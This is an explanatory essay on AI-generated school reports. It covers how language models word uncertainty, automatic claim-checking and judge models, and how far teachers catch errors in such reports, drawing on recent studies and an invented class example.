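A reader can test how a sentence expresses certainty by asking what result would have changed it. If K had answered 20 fractions items, "too few items to judge" would no longer apply. But a model could write "K may be losing confidence" after almost any low score, so the teacher can't judge the strength of the evidence from the word "may".

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models' wording changes with the numbers they are given. They simulated predictions that varied in how likely an event was and how precisely the prediction estimated that likelihood. Nine models read 100 sample values for each prediction and chose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty. A score of 1 meant that stronger phrases always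 went with higher numbers and that the model used every phrase.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however precise the prediction was. Giving them the summary figures directly did not help, so their difficulty was in choosing the words. GPT-5.4 also gave the same answer every time the researchers repeated a question, so a report can be consistent and still describe its uncertainty badly.

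The low score is partly due to the scoring method. When uncertainty was measured by the spread of the values, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Even the least precise predictions were fairly precise, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points for a likelihood near 50%, so a model that never chose "completely uncertain" was arguably right, though it lost marks for this. Even so, the result is another reason to decide in advance how to word statements about chance.

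When a model rewrites a correctly worded statement, it can also change how certain the statement sounds. A school might have one model write a class report, another shorten it for the head and a third turn it into a letter to parents. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewriting makes a statement sound more or less certain, using sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A model judged how certain the sentences sounded, and its judgments matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did.

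When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote scientific findings as news, 32% of the findings sounded more certain and 24% sounded less certain. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often, with 15% sounding more certain and 31% less. When paraphrasing radiology sentences, both models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for some models. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of radiology sentences sounded more certain than the original after one paraphrase, and 40% did after five.

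Instructions to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the same certainty reduced the share of altered news sentences from 64% to 42%, on average across five mostly smaller models. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but that balance doesn't help someone reading a single altered sentence. It is safer to write each version from the original results and copy the cautions word for word, because a summary may already omit the doubts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion.

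### Stating uncertainty to teachers

Research on score reports has dealt with this problem since before language models existed. The teachers in the ETS study had trouble with the standard error of measurement, so printing it beside a score is unlikely to be enough. CenterLine's *Lead With the Reports* (2022), a tribute to the measurement expert Ronald Hambleton, similarly notes that users may not know how to interpret error bars. Hambleton also objected to hiding the explanation in a footnote or a separate guide.

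The advice is to state plainly how the error affects the interpretation. If a subscore is too imprecise to show whether a pupil has met expectations, the report should put the pupil in a category such as "uncertain". For K, that label should go next to the fractions result, where a teacher will see it before acting.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that people who are less comfortable with numbers often misread probabilities, while readers differ widely in what they understand by a word like "likely". A report can give both a word and a number, as in "likely: about 7 in 10 pupils with similar results passed", if there are records to support the figure.

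Hambleton urged testing organisations to show drafts to real users. CenterLine suggests asking those users "What inference do you draw from this report?" and what information they used to reach it. If several teachers read the sentence about platform time and conclude that pupils need more minutes, the sentence has misled them, even though it is accurate.

### Offering explanations and actions honestly

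A report that followed all this advice could still annoy teachers, because they have to decide what to do next and need ideas about what might be wrong as well as reminders of what nobody knows. In *Reporting Scores and Other Results*, Zenisky, O’Donnell and Hambleton (2025) recognise a tension between what users want and what the statistical models strictly support. They also observe that many reports do poorly at giving guidance that users can act on, especially in teaching.

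This is a good objection to reports that only list cautions, but it doesn't justify presenting a guess as a finding. Swailes thought the link between listening and mathematics might be worth investigating, but she objected to basing a programme of daily lessons on what was only a possible explanation.

A report can offer explanations honestly if it keeps them apart from the findings, gives more than one, and says how to choose between them. For the invented class of five-year-olds, it might read:

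> Nine of 30 children missed the listening goal and nine missed the number goal. Six missed both. These data don't show why. Some of the six may be among the youngest, some may not follow the words in spoken instructions, and some may find number itself hard. To find out, you could check dates of birth and give each child one number task with spoken instructions and a similar one that you demonstrate with objects. For now, you could keep instructions short and show the objects as you speak.

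If a child manages the demonstrated task but not the spoken one, the difficulty is more likely to be with language than with number. The suggestion for now takes almost no effort and is easy to drop. A recommendation to reorganise outdoor play for a year would need much stronger evidence, because a mistake would do far more harm.

A report can make some recommendations without explaining why a pupil is having difficulty. Zenisky and colleagues give the example of a reading test that reports a pupil's reading level and lists books at about that level. The advice follows fairly directly from what the test measured, and a pupil who dislikes a book can choose another.

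Even when a report labels its reasons as possibilities, a busy head teacher may remember "listening" and forget the label, and a model asked for ideas about boys may produce the same stereotypes as before. A designer could require each suggested reason to include a check that a teacher can carry out, which would exclude "male learning styles" unless someone can say what to look for. Teachers could also write down their own ideas before they see the model's, so that they start from what they know about the children.

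## Checking a report automatically

Before anyone reads a report, software can compare many of its statements with the source data. The software splits the text into claims and identifies the parts of each one, such as the measure, the group, the value and the direction of any change. It then compares those parts with the source data. If they don't match, the software can flag the claim for a person to check, send it back for correction or block the report.

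The first two steps usually need a language model, because different wordings of the same finding, such as "boys trailed girls by 1.3 marks" and "girls came out 1.3 marks ahead", have to produce the same entry. Ordinary code can do the comparison. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) defines three verdicts on a claim: "support", "refute" and "not enough info". "Refute" means that the claim is contradicted, and "not enough info" means that it is unsupported.

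### The invented report, claim by claim

A simple checker that knows only the four fields would handle the seven claims in the invented report like this:

| Claim | Fields | Source data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rose 8%. | Mean score, whole class, 8%, up | Up 6.7%, or 4 percentage points | Contradicted |
| Boys are falling behind. | Score gap, boys and girls, no value, widening | Boys 1.3 marks lower in spring, no separate autumn averages | Unsupported |
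| Boys are less engaged. | Engagement, boys and girls, no value, lower for boys | No engagement figures for either group | Unsupported |
| Lower engagement causes the gap. | No field for causes | Nothing about causes | Cannot judge |
| Pupil K has not grasped fractions. | No field for understanding | 1 of 4 items right | Cannot judge |
| More platform time raises scores. | Minutes and scores, whole class, no value, up | r = 0.35 | Passes, wrongly |
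| Pupils should get more platform time. | No field for advice | Nothing to compare | Cannot judge |

The claim about platform time passes because its direction, "up", matches a positive correlation. To prevent this, the designer can add a field for the kind of claim, with words such as "raises" and "because" marking a claim as causal. The data sheet for this class already has the line "Evidence about cause: none", and a rule can reject any causal claim when that line is present. Similarly, the line "Enough items to judge: no" can rule out any statement about what K understands. The person who prepared the data decided that four items are too few, and the checker only applies that decision.

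A checker that starts from the text also can't detect omissions, such as the missing caution that the rise in scores could be due to chance. A designer can catch omissions with a second list of statements that every report must contain.

### Rules, entailment and model judges

Exact rules work best for checking numbers. *MM-ReportBench* (2026), a test of reports that models write from tables, turns each numerical claim into a question whose answer should be the claimed value. Three models each write and run a database query to answer it, and the claim passes if at least two of them agree within 1%.

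That tolerance would work badly for some school figures. The invented class's mean rose by 6.67%. A report of "6.7%" would pass but "7%" would fail, although most readers would accept it as rounding. In a school of 1,000 pupils, a headcount that was wrong by nine would pass. A better check rounds the true figure to as many digits as the report uses and then requires an exact match.

Rules can also test words such as "most" by counting pupils. When Eida and colleagues had models write such tests as short programs, they showed the models the column headings but not the values, so that the models could not tailor the programs to the answers. For the best model, the programs' results matched human annotators' judgments 97.5% of the time. But each model wrote the tests for its own statements, so if a model misinterprets a column heading, the same mistake can appear in both the statement and the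 test.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) points out that citing sources and looking for errors afterwards cannot guarantee that the number on the screen is the one in the database, and proposes having software enforce the match. Matching numbers alone is not enough, because a report can attach a number from the data to the wrong group.

**Textual entailment** is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Given "In spring the 12 boys averaged 12.1 and the 13 girls 13.4", the sentence "Girls averaged more than boys" follows, "Boys averaged more than girls" is contradicted, and "Boys find the work harder" neither follows nor is contradicted. An entailment check can handle wording that nobody wrote a rule for, and it suits sources that are text, such as a teacher's notes. For a table of marks, someone first has to turn the figures into sentences, and the checker may then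 make mistakes with the numbers.

A model judge can do the same job and also follow broader instructions, such as looking for diagnoses or hints about causes. That makes it the most flexible method, but its verdicts are harder to predict than a rule's.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that combines these methods to check its own explanations of what happens inside a language model. It splits each explanation into claims, compares the numerical ones directly with the data, and has a model assess the more abstract ones. Users see each verdict with its evidence. The same model writes and assesses the explanations, so the tool's designers added hard-coded rules and fixed the settings to keep the verdicts from varying at random, though a consistent verdict can still be wrong.

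### Misses and false alarms

A checker can err by passing a false claim or by rejecting a true one. Aarnes and Setty (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. They took real claims containing numbers, each with written evidence, and changed the numbers so that true claims became false.

GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 74.0% of the altered claims and accepted 78.1% of the original true ones. In many of the altered claims it wrongly accepted, the researchers had replaced the digits with # symbols, a fault that is unlikely in a school report. Excluding claims with this fault, it rejected roughly 87% of the altered claims.

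These rates would produce many false alarms in a school. Suppose reports on a class make 175 claims and nine are false. A checker that rejects 87% of false claims and 22% of true ones would catch about eight of the nine, but it would also flag about 36 true claims. More than four in five flags would be false alarms, and a teacher who looked into every one might soon stop looking. Comparing a claim with a table of marks is probably easier than fact-checking, so a checker could do better on class reports.

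Training helped a great deal. After Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on both original and altered claims, it rejected 97.7% of false claims and accepted 93.2% of true ones. When they trained it on the original claims alone, it accepted 95.8% of the true ones but rejected only 8.7% of the altered ones. A developer who tested that second version only on correct reports would miss this weakness.

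Checkers also miss claims that are absent from the source more often than claims that the source contradicts. In *When Citations Mislead* (2026), seven models compared claims with legal decisions. The model best at spotting contradictions, GLM-4.7, wrongly passed 1.18% of contradicted claims but 9.55% of claims that were absent from the decision. In school reports, absent claims would include invented causes and diagnoses.

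A judge can have a high detection rate because it flags many steps, including correct ones. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors in chains of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the faulty steps, more than either of the other two judges, but also flagged 29.6% of the correct ones. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 92.0% and flagged 10.4%, which makes it the more useful judge. When the judges assessed whole chains, they reported an error in 40% to 55% of the flawless ones. These models are no longer current and the task was different from checking a report, but anyone choosing a judge still needs to know both how many errors it catches and how often it flags correct work.

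### A judge that marks each error

In their August 2026 comparison of models that write text from data, Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to mark errors. They gave it the data and the text, and for each error it returned the words at fault, a short reason and one of four types: incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading or other.

The judge's instructions include an example text about an actor born in 1981. The text gives the year as 1991, which is incorrect, and calls her popular, which the data cannot confirm. It also says she "used to be" an actor, which misleadingly suggests that she is dead. The judge is instructed to accept rounding and ignore omissions, so the reading report that left out three pupils would lose no marks for omitting them.

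Three of the researchers marked 240 texts themselves. For each of the five kinds of data, the team compared the average number of errors that people and the judge found in each of four systems' texts. The correlation ranged from 0.73 for ice hockey to 0.94 for phone specifications and weather. This is reasonable evidence that the judge's error counts can distinguish better systems from worse ones, though each correlation rests on only four points. The correlations don't show that the judge finds the right errors in any one text, which is what a teacher needs it to do.

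When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same texts as GPT-5.1, the two models' total error counts for each text correlated at 0.67, but their counts of misleading passages correlated at only 0.33 and their counts of uncheckable passages at 0.26. In the same 48 weather reports, Gemini marked 57 passages as misleading and GPT-5.1 marked 7.

People did no better with misleading passages. The three researchers' agreement on how many each text contained was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 for incorrect facts. Because they disagreed this much, a judge can hardly match human opinion on misleading passages.

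### Flag, repair or block

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If the system repairs the text, a false alarm wastes a little computing time and may lose a correct sentence. If it flags the claim, the teacher wastes attention on it, and if it blocks the report, the teacher gets nothing. A strict checker therefore makes more sense for repairs than for blocking.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens) describes a system that checks and repairs its own reports. "Agentic" means that several language models with separate roles pass work to one another. One model receives a table of SHAP values and explains a prediction in up to ten sentences, covering the four most important factors. A second model reads the text and extracts each factor's rank, sign and value. Ordinary code compares these with the table and lists the mismatches, and then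 the first model rewrites the text. The cycle repeats until the code finds no mismatches or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

One text about a student contained all three kinds of error, and the extraction found every one. The text gave 5 instead of 4 for how often the student went out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking, and swapped the ranks of going out and past failures.

The main test used 100 cases from five datasets, including one on whether students pass an exam. An older DeepSeek model wrote the starting texts, and the researchers chose the worst of four batches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of unfaithful texts fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Telling Claude which entry was wrong was enough. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did better with explicit corrections, which left 5 unfaithful texts instead of 14.

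These counts come from the system's own extraction, which makes mistakes, and some of the remaining errors were false alarms. For example, one text called one factor's effect slight and another's minor, and the extracting model could not rank them. Rewriting sometimes fixed this by adding phrases such as "second most impactful", which would also help a human reader.

He and Martens did not count the unfaithful texts that the system passed, because checking so many texts by hand was impractical. They cite an earlier validation in which a similar method missed none. The scoring also counts a missing value as correct, so "many absences" passes without a figure, and a model could improve its score by writing more vaguely.

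Having five models extract the information and vote reduced Claude's unfaithful texts from 3 to 1. For DeepSeek with explicit corrections, voting increased them from 5 to 9, apparently because weaker models outvoted DeepSeek. Adding another model to improve the flow of the text undid most of the benefit, leaving 25 or 28 unfaithful texts, depending on the version. That model sometimes suggested grouping similar factors, which changed their order, or reversing an effect to fit common sense. A system that polishes its reports should therefore check their faithfulness again afterwards.

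The system can correct a wrong rank, sign or value because the table contains the right one. An unsupported claim has no correct version in the table, so the system has to delete it or replace it with an approved sentence.

*TeachMateGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) writes science questions for teachers in Bangladesh and uses both blocking and flagging. If the textbook passages it finds cover too few of the requested concepts, it writes nothing and prompts for a more specific request. It never automatically deletes a question it has written, but it sends poorly supported ones to the teacher, weakest first, with a report on what is wrong. A reporting system could similarly write nothing about K's performance on fractions until K has answered enough items.

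Flags are more useful when they point to the words at fault. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) marked possible problems directly on a digital textbook's generated responses, and specialists then agreed more often about which responses were best.

### A ledger that has to add up

In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) combined strict rules for the text with a separate check on the advice. They wanted schools to be able to run a prediction and its explanation on a laptop, without sending pupils' records anywhere.

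Their example is how much advanced mathematics courses raise an American student's chance of going on to a four-year college. The data cover 9,167 students from a national study that began in 2009. The analysis behind the report used an X-learner, a method that estimates the effect of such a course on each individual from data on students who did and did not take one. The estimated rise averaged 23 percentage points.

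The team then broke down each student's estimate into a ledger of contributions. This is one of them:

| Entry | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average effect | +0.2289 |
| Attends a private school | −0.0463 |
| Above-average mathematics score | −0.0409 |
| Below-average socioeconomic status | +0.0382 |
| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +0.0306 |
| Mathematics score combined with school climate | −0.0156 |
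| Residual | +0.0201 |
| Estimated effect | +0.2150 |

The entries must sum to the estimate. Checking the sum catches arithmetic errors, but it can't show that the contributions are right, because the residual is whatever remains after the other entries are subtracted. The residual does show how much is unexplained, whereas SHAP would spread that amount across the factors.

A larger language model turned each ledger into prose. It had to state each listed factor's value and contribution, and it could interpret them only with phrases from a small pool, such as "lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits". Software derived these phrases from the fitted statistical model. Factors that are categories, such as the type of school, had no phrase, so the language model was not allowed to invent a reason why private schools might reduce the benefit.

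Some unsupported wording still got into the report. The published text for this student recommends the course because the effect is "clearly distinguishable from zero", but the ledger contains no margin of error. The rule for recommending the course required only that the estimate be above zero.

Pan and colleagues used about 7,000 of these texts to train a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 2 billion active parameters. The trained model receives only a student's characteristics, and produces its own estimate, ledger, explanation and advice. A four-layer audit then examines the results:

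1. The ledger must add up, each listed factor must appear in the prose with its value and contribution, and every number in the prose must come from the ledger.
2. The factors named should be the ones that really influence the estimate.
3. The advice should match what the upstream analysis implies or, in a simulation, what the true effect implies.
4. The model should not recommend the course to students whom it would harm.

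The first layer compares the text with the small model's own ledger, so the text can pass even if that ledger differs from the upstream one.

### The same advice for 1,834 students

The team tested the model on 1,834 students whose data it had not seen in training. The texts for 98.8% of them passed the audit in full, and the rest had minor slips, such as a direction word that didn't fit the sign of a small contribution. The advice was much less impressive:

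| | Small model: take the course | Small model: do not |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream analysis: take the course | 1,800 | 0 |
| Upstream analysis: do not | 34 | 0 |

The model agreed with the upstream analysis for 1,800 of the 1,834 students, or 98.1%, but it recommended advanced mathematics to every student. It therefore matched all of the positive recommendations and none of the negative ones, an average of 50%, the same as expected from tossing a coin. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. Always recommending advanced mathematics would be expected to give 98.1% agreement, so kappa is (0.981 − 0.981) / (1 − 0.981), or 0.

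The small model's estimates were closer to the average than the upstream estimates, ranging from +0.005 to +0.547 rather than from −0.226 to +0.612. None were negative, so they never gave a reason to advise against the course. The model's training data included very few students with negative estimates.

Nobody knows whether the course would have harmed those 34 students. Each student either took it or didn't, so no one can observe its effect on that student, and the upstream estimates are noisy. The small model may have been right about some of the students. To find out how often such advice is wrong, Pan and colleagues needed data for which they knew the truth.

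The simulated students had 21 characteristics, three of which changed the effect of a treatment. The treatment benefited 97.1% of students in one version and 72.5% in the other. The small model learned either from the true effects or from X-learner estimates of them. The table shows how many of the students who would clearly be harmed by the treatment were advised to take it, averaged over five runs.

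| Students who benefit | Upstream effects | Harmed students advised to take it: upstream | Harmed students advised to take it: small model | Texts that passed the grounding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.1% | True | 0% | 28.9% | 99.8% |
| 97.1% | Estimated | 92.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 72.5% | True | 0% | 2.8% | 99.8% |
| 72.5% | Estimated | 38.6% | 36.5% | 99.8% |

The last column stays the same whether the advice is nearly always safe or always harmful. When the small model learned from estimates and 97.1% of students benefited from the treatment, it recommended the treatment to everyone the treatment would harm. Its advice was still correct for 97.1% of students, the same share that benefited.

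The explanations also got worse when the model learned from estimated effects. About 26% of the factors they named had no influence on the treatment's effect, compared with none when the model learned from the true effects. The texts still passed the automatic check because they matched their own ledgers.

Pan and colleagues emphasise that most of these errors came from the upstream analysis. In the first row, however, the upstream advice was perfect, and the small model still recommended the treatment to 28.9% of the students it would harm. Training a small model can therefore add dangerous errors when harmful cases are rare.

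The audit did reveal the problem in its third and fourth layers, but a supplier might advertise only the 98.8%. Pan and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, either comparing accuracy with that of always giving the most common advice, or basing decisions on confidence intervals. A system that uses confidence intervals could withhold its recommendation when a student's interval includes zero.

### When the source is wrong

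The fourth layer requires knowing whom the treatment would harm, which real school data don't show. An automatic check of a school report can therefore establish that the text is faithful to its source, but the source may be wrong. For example, a report would still pass if it correctly repeated a mean that counted an absent pupil as zero.

Other checks can catch some of these errors before the language model writes anything. For example, a program can compare every zero with the attendance register. A developer can also run a predictive model on simulated pupils whose true results are known, as Pan and colleagues did.

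Some errors cannot be detected from the data. The estimates for advanced mathematics are sound only if the 17 characteristics in the analysis include everything that affects both taking the course and going to college. If ambitious students are more likely to do both, and the data don't fully capture ambition, the estimated benefit is too large for many students, even though every ledger still adds up. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this assumption, and they leave for later work how strong a missing factor would have to be to overturn the results.

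The label on a checked report should describe what the software compared, for example "The figures in this report match the school's records." The word "Verified" alone suggests to a teacher that the conclusions are true as well.

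## What teachers catch and miss when they review a report

Automatic checks cannot show that the source data are right or that a conclusion is true, so the makers of reporting systems usually leave the final check to a teacher. Because teachers know their pupils, they can catch mistakes that no program could, but they may be unable to notice a mistake in a calculation they never see.

### What teachers know and what they cannot see

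*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) includes comments that teachers in Greece left at the end of a survey on AI grading. One teacher asked whether AI could perceive "a student's absence due to illness", or lessons missed because a teacher was away. Others mentioned learning difficulties and trouble at home. About three-quarters of the comments expressing reservations were about individual circumstances like these, and the rest were about technical limits.

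Teachers use such knowledge when they edit AI text. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI draft that praised a student's correct answer and ended "Keep it up!" The teacher kept the statement that the answer was correct but replaced the praise with a warning about possible plagiarism.

Other faults leave no trace in the classroom. The table gives examples for the invented class.

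| Fault in the report | What would reveal it | Does the teacher have it? |
|---|---|---|
| K's low fractions score appears without the nurse visit that cut the quiz short. | Memory of the day | Yes |
| "Engagement" means minutes logged in, including lunch breaks. | The definition of the measure | Only if the report gives it |
| The spring mean counts an absent pupil as zero. | The list of marks behind the mean | Only if the report links to it |
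| K's homework record lowered the predicted risk, but the text presents it as a concern. | The list of attributions | Only if the supplier shows it |
| The prompt asked why boys were behind. | The prompt | Only if the supplier shows it |

A head or governor is less able to catch errors than a teacher, because they often know neither the child nor the calculation. Teachers can also miss errors because their own beliefs are wrong. Borchers and colleagues point out that some teachers still believe in learning styles, despite the evidence against them. Such a teacher would see nothing wrong with an explanation based on "male learning styles".

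### Why a preferred report may still be wrong

Deriyeva and Paassen showed 12 people with university teaching experience three versions of a dashboard that estimated students' skills. One version had no explanations, another had explanations and recommendations from teachers, which two teachers had cross-checked, and the third had text from Qwen 32B, a mid-sized language model. Each version showed the same kind of data for two simulated students. Participants saw all three in random order and rated each on questionnaires about satisfaction and trust.

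The results are Cohen's d values, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, a value of 0.8 or more is a large effect.

| Comparison | Skill explanations | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' text over no text | 0.82 | 2.40 |
| Model's text over no text | 2.20 | 3.65 |
| Model's text over teachers' text | 1.34 | 0.95 |

These are very large differences in opinion, but the questionnaires did not test whether participants could tell a correct explanation from a wrong one. Someone could have given top marks to a text that described the effect of a student's practice backwards. Because the students were simulated, participants also could not compare the text with a person they knew, which is a teacher's main advantage as a reviewer. No real student followed the recommendations, so the study cannot show whether they were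 good advice.

Deriyeva and Paassen acknowledge that their sample was small and homogeneous and that the teachers' text was imperfect. They also suggest that educators liked the model's text because it was longer and more detailed. If so, educators might have liked longer explanations by teachers just as much.

Length can mislead readers in other ways. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each read one feedback message on a mathematics learning goal and guessed whether an expert, a peer or a language model had written it. They identified the model's messages 36% of the time, when random guessing would give 33%. Their guesses were related to the message's length, but not to its quality as researchers had coded it. They also rated the model's feedback more highly when they thought a person had written it. But when they revised the learning goal, they took up more of the better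 feedback, so their revisions reflected its quality better than their opinions did.

Inconsistent numbers are easier to notice than inconsistent prose. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), secondary teachers noticed that an AI grading system scored inconsistently, and they often ignored or adjusted its scores. They still valued its written comments. Some of that trust may have been justified, but a teacher who sees at once that two similar essays got different scores may not notice that the comments on them applied different standards. In a survey, 18% of the teachers called the feedback incorrect or misleading, and another 24% called it vague or unhelpful.

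### What happens when the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. To measure it, researchers need to give people output with known errors. Goulas and colleagues did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise, a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw one with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had.

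When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 marks away from the fair one if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.6 if they thought an AI system had. The gap was therefore about 14% larger with the AI label, or an estimated 22% (0.3 marks) larger after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and regions. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average gap was 1.9 marks with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, which is no clear difference.

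The size of these gaps is more worrying than the effect of the label. The suggested mark was three marks out, and anyone could work out the right one by counting the correct answers. Yet even in the harsh case, teachers' marks were about half as far out as the suggestion. The experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion and how much from how teachers usually mark.

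The teachers showed this extra deference even though they generally distrusted AI. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. The effect seemed strongest among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

"Pupil K has not grasped fractions" is also a harsh judgement. If the result for marks holds for written reports, teachers would be more likely to leave that sentence unchanged when they think a machine wrote it than when they think a colleague did.

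*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested a task closer to reviewing a data report. Marketing and sales professionals examined AI analyses of marketing data, with plain-language explanations of the code. Although the researchers repeatedly warned them that the AI often made mistakes and told them to look for some, they frequently missed flaws serious enough to lead to a bad decision. Many of these flaws required no technical knowledge to spot. A line on a school report asking users to check it for accuracy is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself.

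In ordinary use, many teachers make few changes to the feedback a model drafts for them. Borchers and colleagues analysed 1,349 drafts of feedback on students' short answers, which GPT-4 and later DeepSeek-V3 had written for 117 teachers, most of them in Brazil as far as the study records. Teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, and 57 of the 117 never edited any. These figures do not show whether teachers missed errors, because nobody counted how many drafts were wrong, and the average teacher handled only about a dozen. A teacher in a hurry may also send a draft that is just good enough, so sending it unchanged does not show agreement. Still, a developer cannot assume that teachers will routinely correct what the model writes.

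*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent where experts did tasks from their own work. It found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The Greek teachers were experts on a familiar task, but the pupil was fictional and their reward was a donation of €0.50 to charity. Teachers may well take more care when the report is about one of their own pupils.

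Teachers may also be less careful when making a correction takes a lot of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI. A reporting system should therefore make changing or deleting a claim as easy as approving it.

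### Links from claims to evidence

A reviewer also needs a quick way to see what a claim is based on. Tahir (2026) built a tool for this in *Design and Study of Evidence-Linked AI Support for Reviewing Multi-Source Student Synthesis*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland. The material came from 104 university students who had read ten texts, some irrelevant or fake, and written a short account of biodiversity loss. GPT-5 judged which of 12 main ideas each account covered. For each idea, a reviewer could open a card with the model's reasoning and a quotation from the student's text.

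Three people affiliated with the university, one of them also a practising school teacher, tried the system. Each thought aloud while reviewing two students' work without AI, then the same work with AI, and then a new student's work. Tahir concludes that all three worked in a "verification-first" way, checking AI claims against the student's text before accepting them.

Their comments support this, but the activity logs are less clear. One participant opened no evidence cards in the first AI-assisted case, and the school teacher opened none in her last. They may have checked by rereading the student's text instead, or relied on the summary.

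The study could not test whether the participants would catch an invented quotation, because none of them encountered one. In an early design, the model checked its own quotations and sometimes confirmed ones that did not exist. Tahir therefore used ordinary code to compare each quotation with the student's text. The participants did find a subtler fault. The model sometimes used a real quotation as evidence that a student had covered an idea when the student had barely touched on it.

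The participants probably looked more careful than usual because they had already formed an opinion of two of the three students before they saw the AI's verdict, and because thinking aloud encourages people to explain and justify what they do. With only three participants, the study cannot show how often teachers check claims.

A study this small is useful mainly for finding problems and their causes. The whole-class percentages confused all three participants because the display did not show what had been counted. That is enough reason to fix the display, for example by writing "10 of the 25 pupils who sat the quiz" instead of "40%". The participants found the written class summary easier to understand, but readers will have difficulty checking a summary if they don't understand the figures behind it.

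Links in a school report should open the records, not more text from a model. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested three aids for people checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages, and explanations by a language model. The explanations let people judge quickly, but made them trust the tool too much and detect fewer errors.

"K got 1 of 4 fractions items right" should link to the four questions with K's answers. The class mean should link to the list of marks, where a zero for an absent pupil would stand out. "Boys are less engaged" would have nothing to link to, so the teacher would have a reason to doubt it.

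### How much the reader depends on the system

Lorié and Dadey describe a continuum of human dependence on AI, and argue that greater dependence poses a greater threat to validity, meaning how far the evidence justifies the interpretation and use of results. To place a case on the continuum, it helps to ask whether the person can judge the AI's output and whether they can manage without it.

They put test writers who use AI to draft sample questions at the low end. These experts can recognise a bad question, rewrite it or find material elsewhere. They put teachers at the high end if they receive recommendations that a system produces directly from pupils' answers and cannot evaluate them. These teachers depend on the system even more if all their pupils are enrolled in its programme.

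One report can contain both claims that are easy for a teacher to judge and claims that are hard to judge. K's teacher can easily judge "K got 1 of 4 fractions items right" by looking at the quiz. "K has a 70% risk of failing the summer exam" is much harder to judge because it depends on a statistical model and on other pupils' records.

The three remedies that Lorié and Dadey propose for cases at the high end would help K's teacher to different degrees:

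- **Base recommendations on a well-founded assessment model.** This gives specialists a stated estimate of what K knows, which they can test before the system reaches a school. It does not make the estimate any easier for K's teacher to check.
- **Let teachers ask what a recommendation is based on.** This helps if the answer leads to the evidence. If the answer is only another fluent explanation, it may make teachers less likely to notice a mistake.
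- **Make it easy to teach something else.** A teacher who doubts the advice needs a practical alternative. If the platform assigns K a workbook automatically and cancelling it is awkward, K will probably get the workbook.

Lorié and Dadey also show that the person who receives a result can share the checking with others. When software scores essays, experts first choose examples of work at each level and score many essays by hand, and staff check quality throughout. A reporting system could similarly have specialists examine the calculations and prompts, leaving teachers to judge whether the result fits the child.

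### Asking a chatbot about the report

A chatbot beside the report is one way to let teachers ask what a claim is based on. Davalos and colleagues added one to their dashboard of pupils' eye movements after teachers said they wanted to ask questions about the report as well as read it. At an earlier workshop, teachers had asked for the chatbot to cite its data sources or point to the patterns behind its summaries.

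Two teachers then tried the prototype chatbot. Both found it helpful for interpreting charts and unfamiliar measures, and liked asking questions in ordinary language. But they worried about whether its answers were accurate, especially when they could not check them against the raw data, and asked for a way to validate them. They also wanted it to run new analyses on request, such as grouping pupils in ways the teachers chose. The team assessed how usable and understandable the chatbot was, but did not measure how many of its answers were correct.

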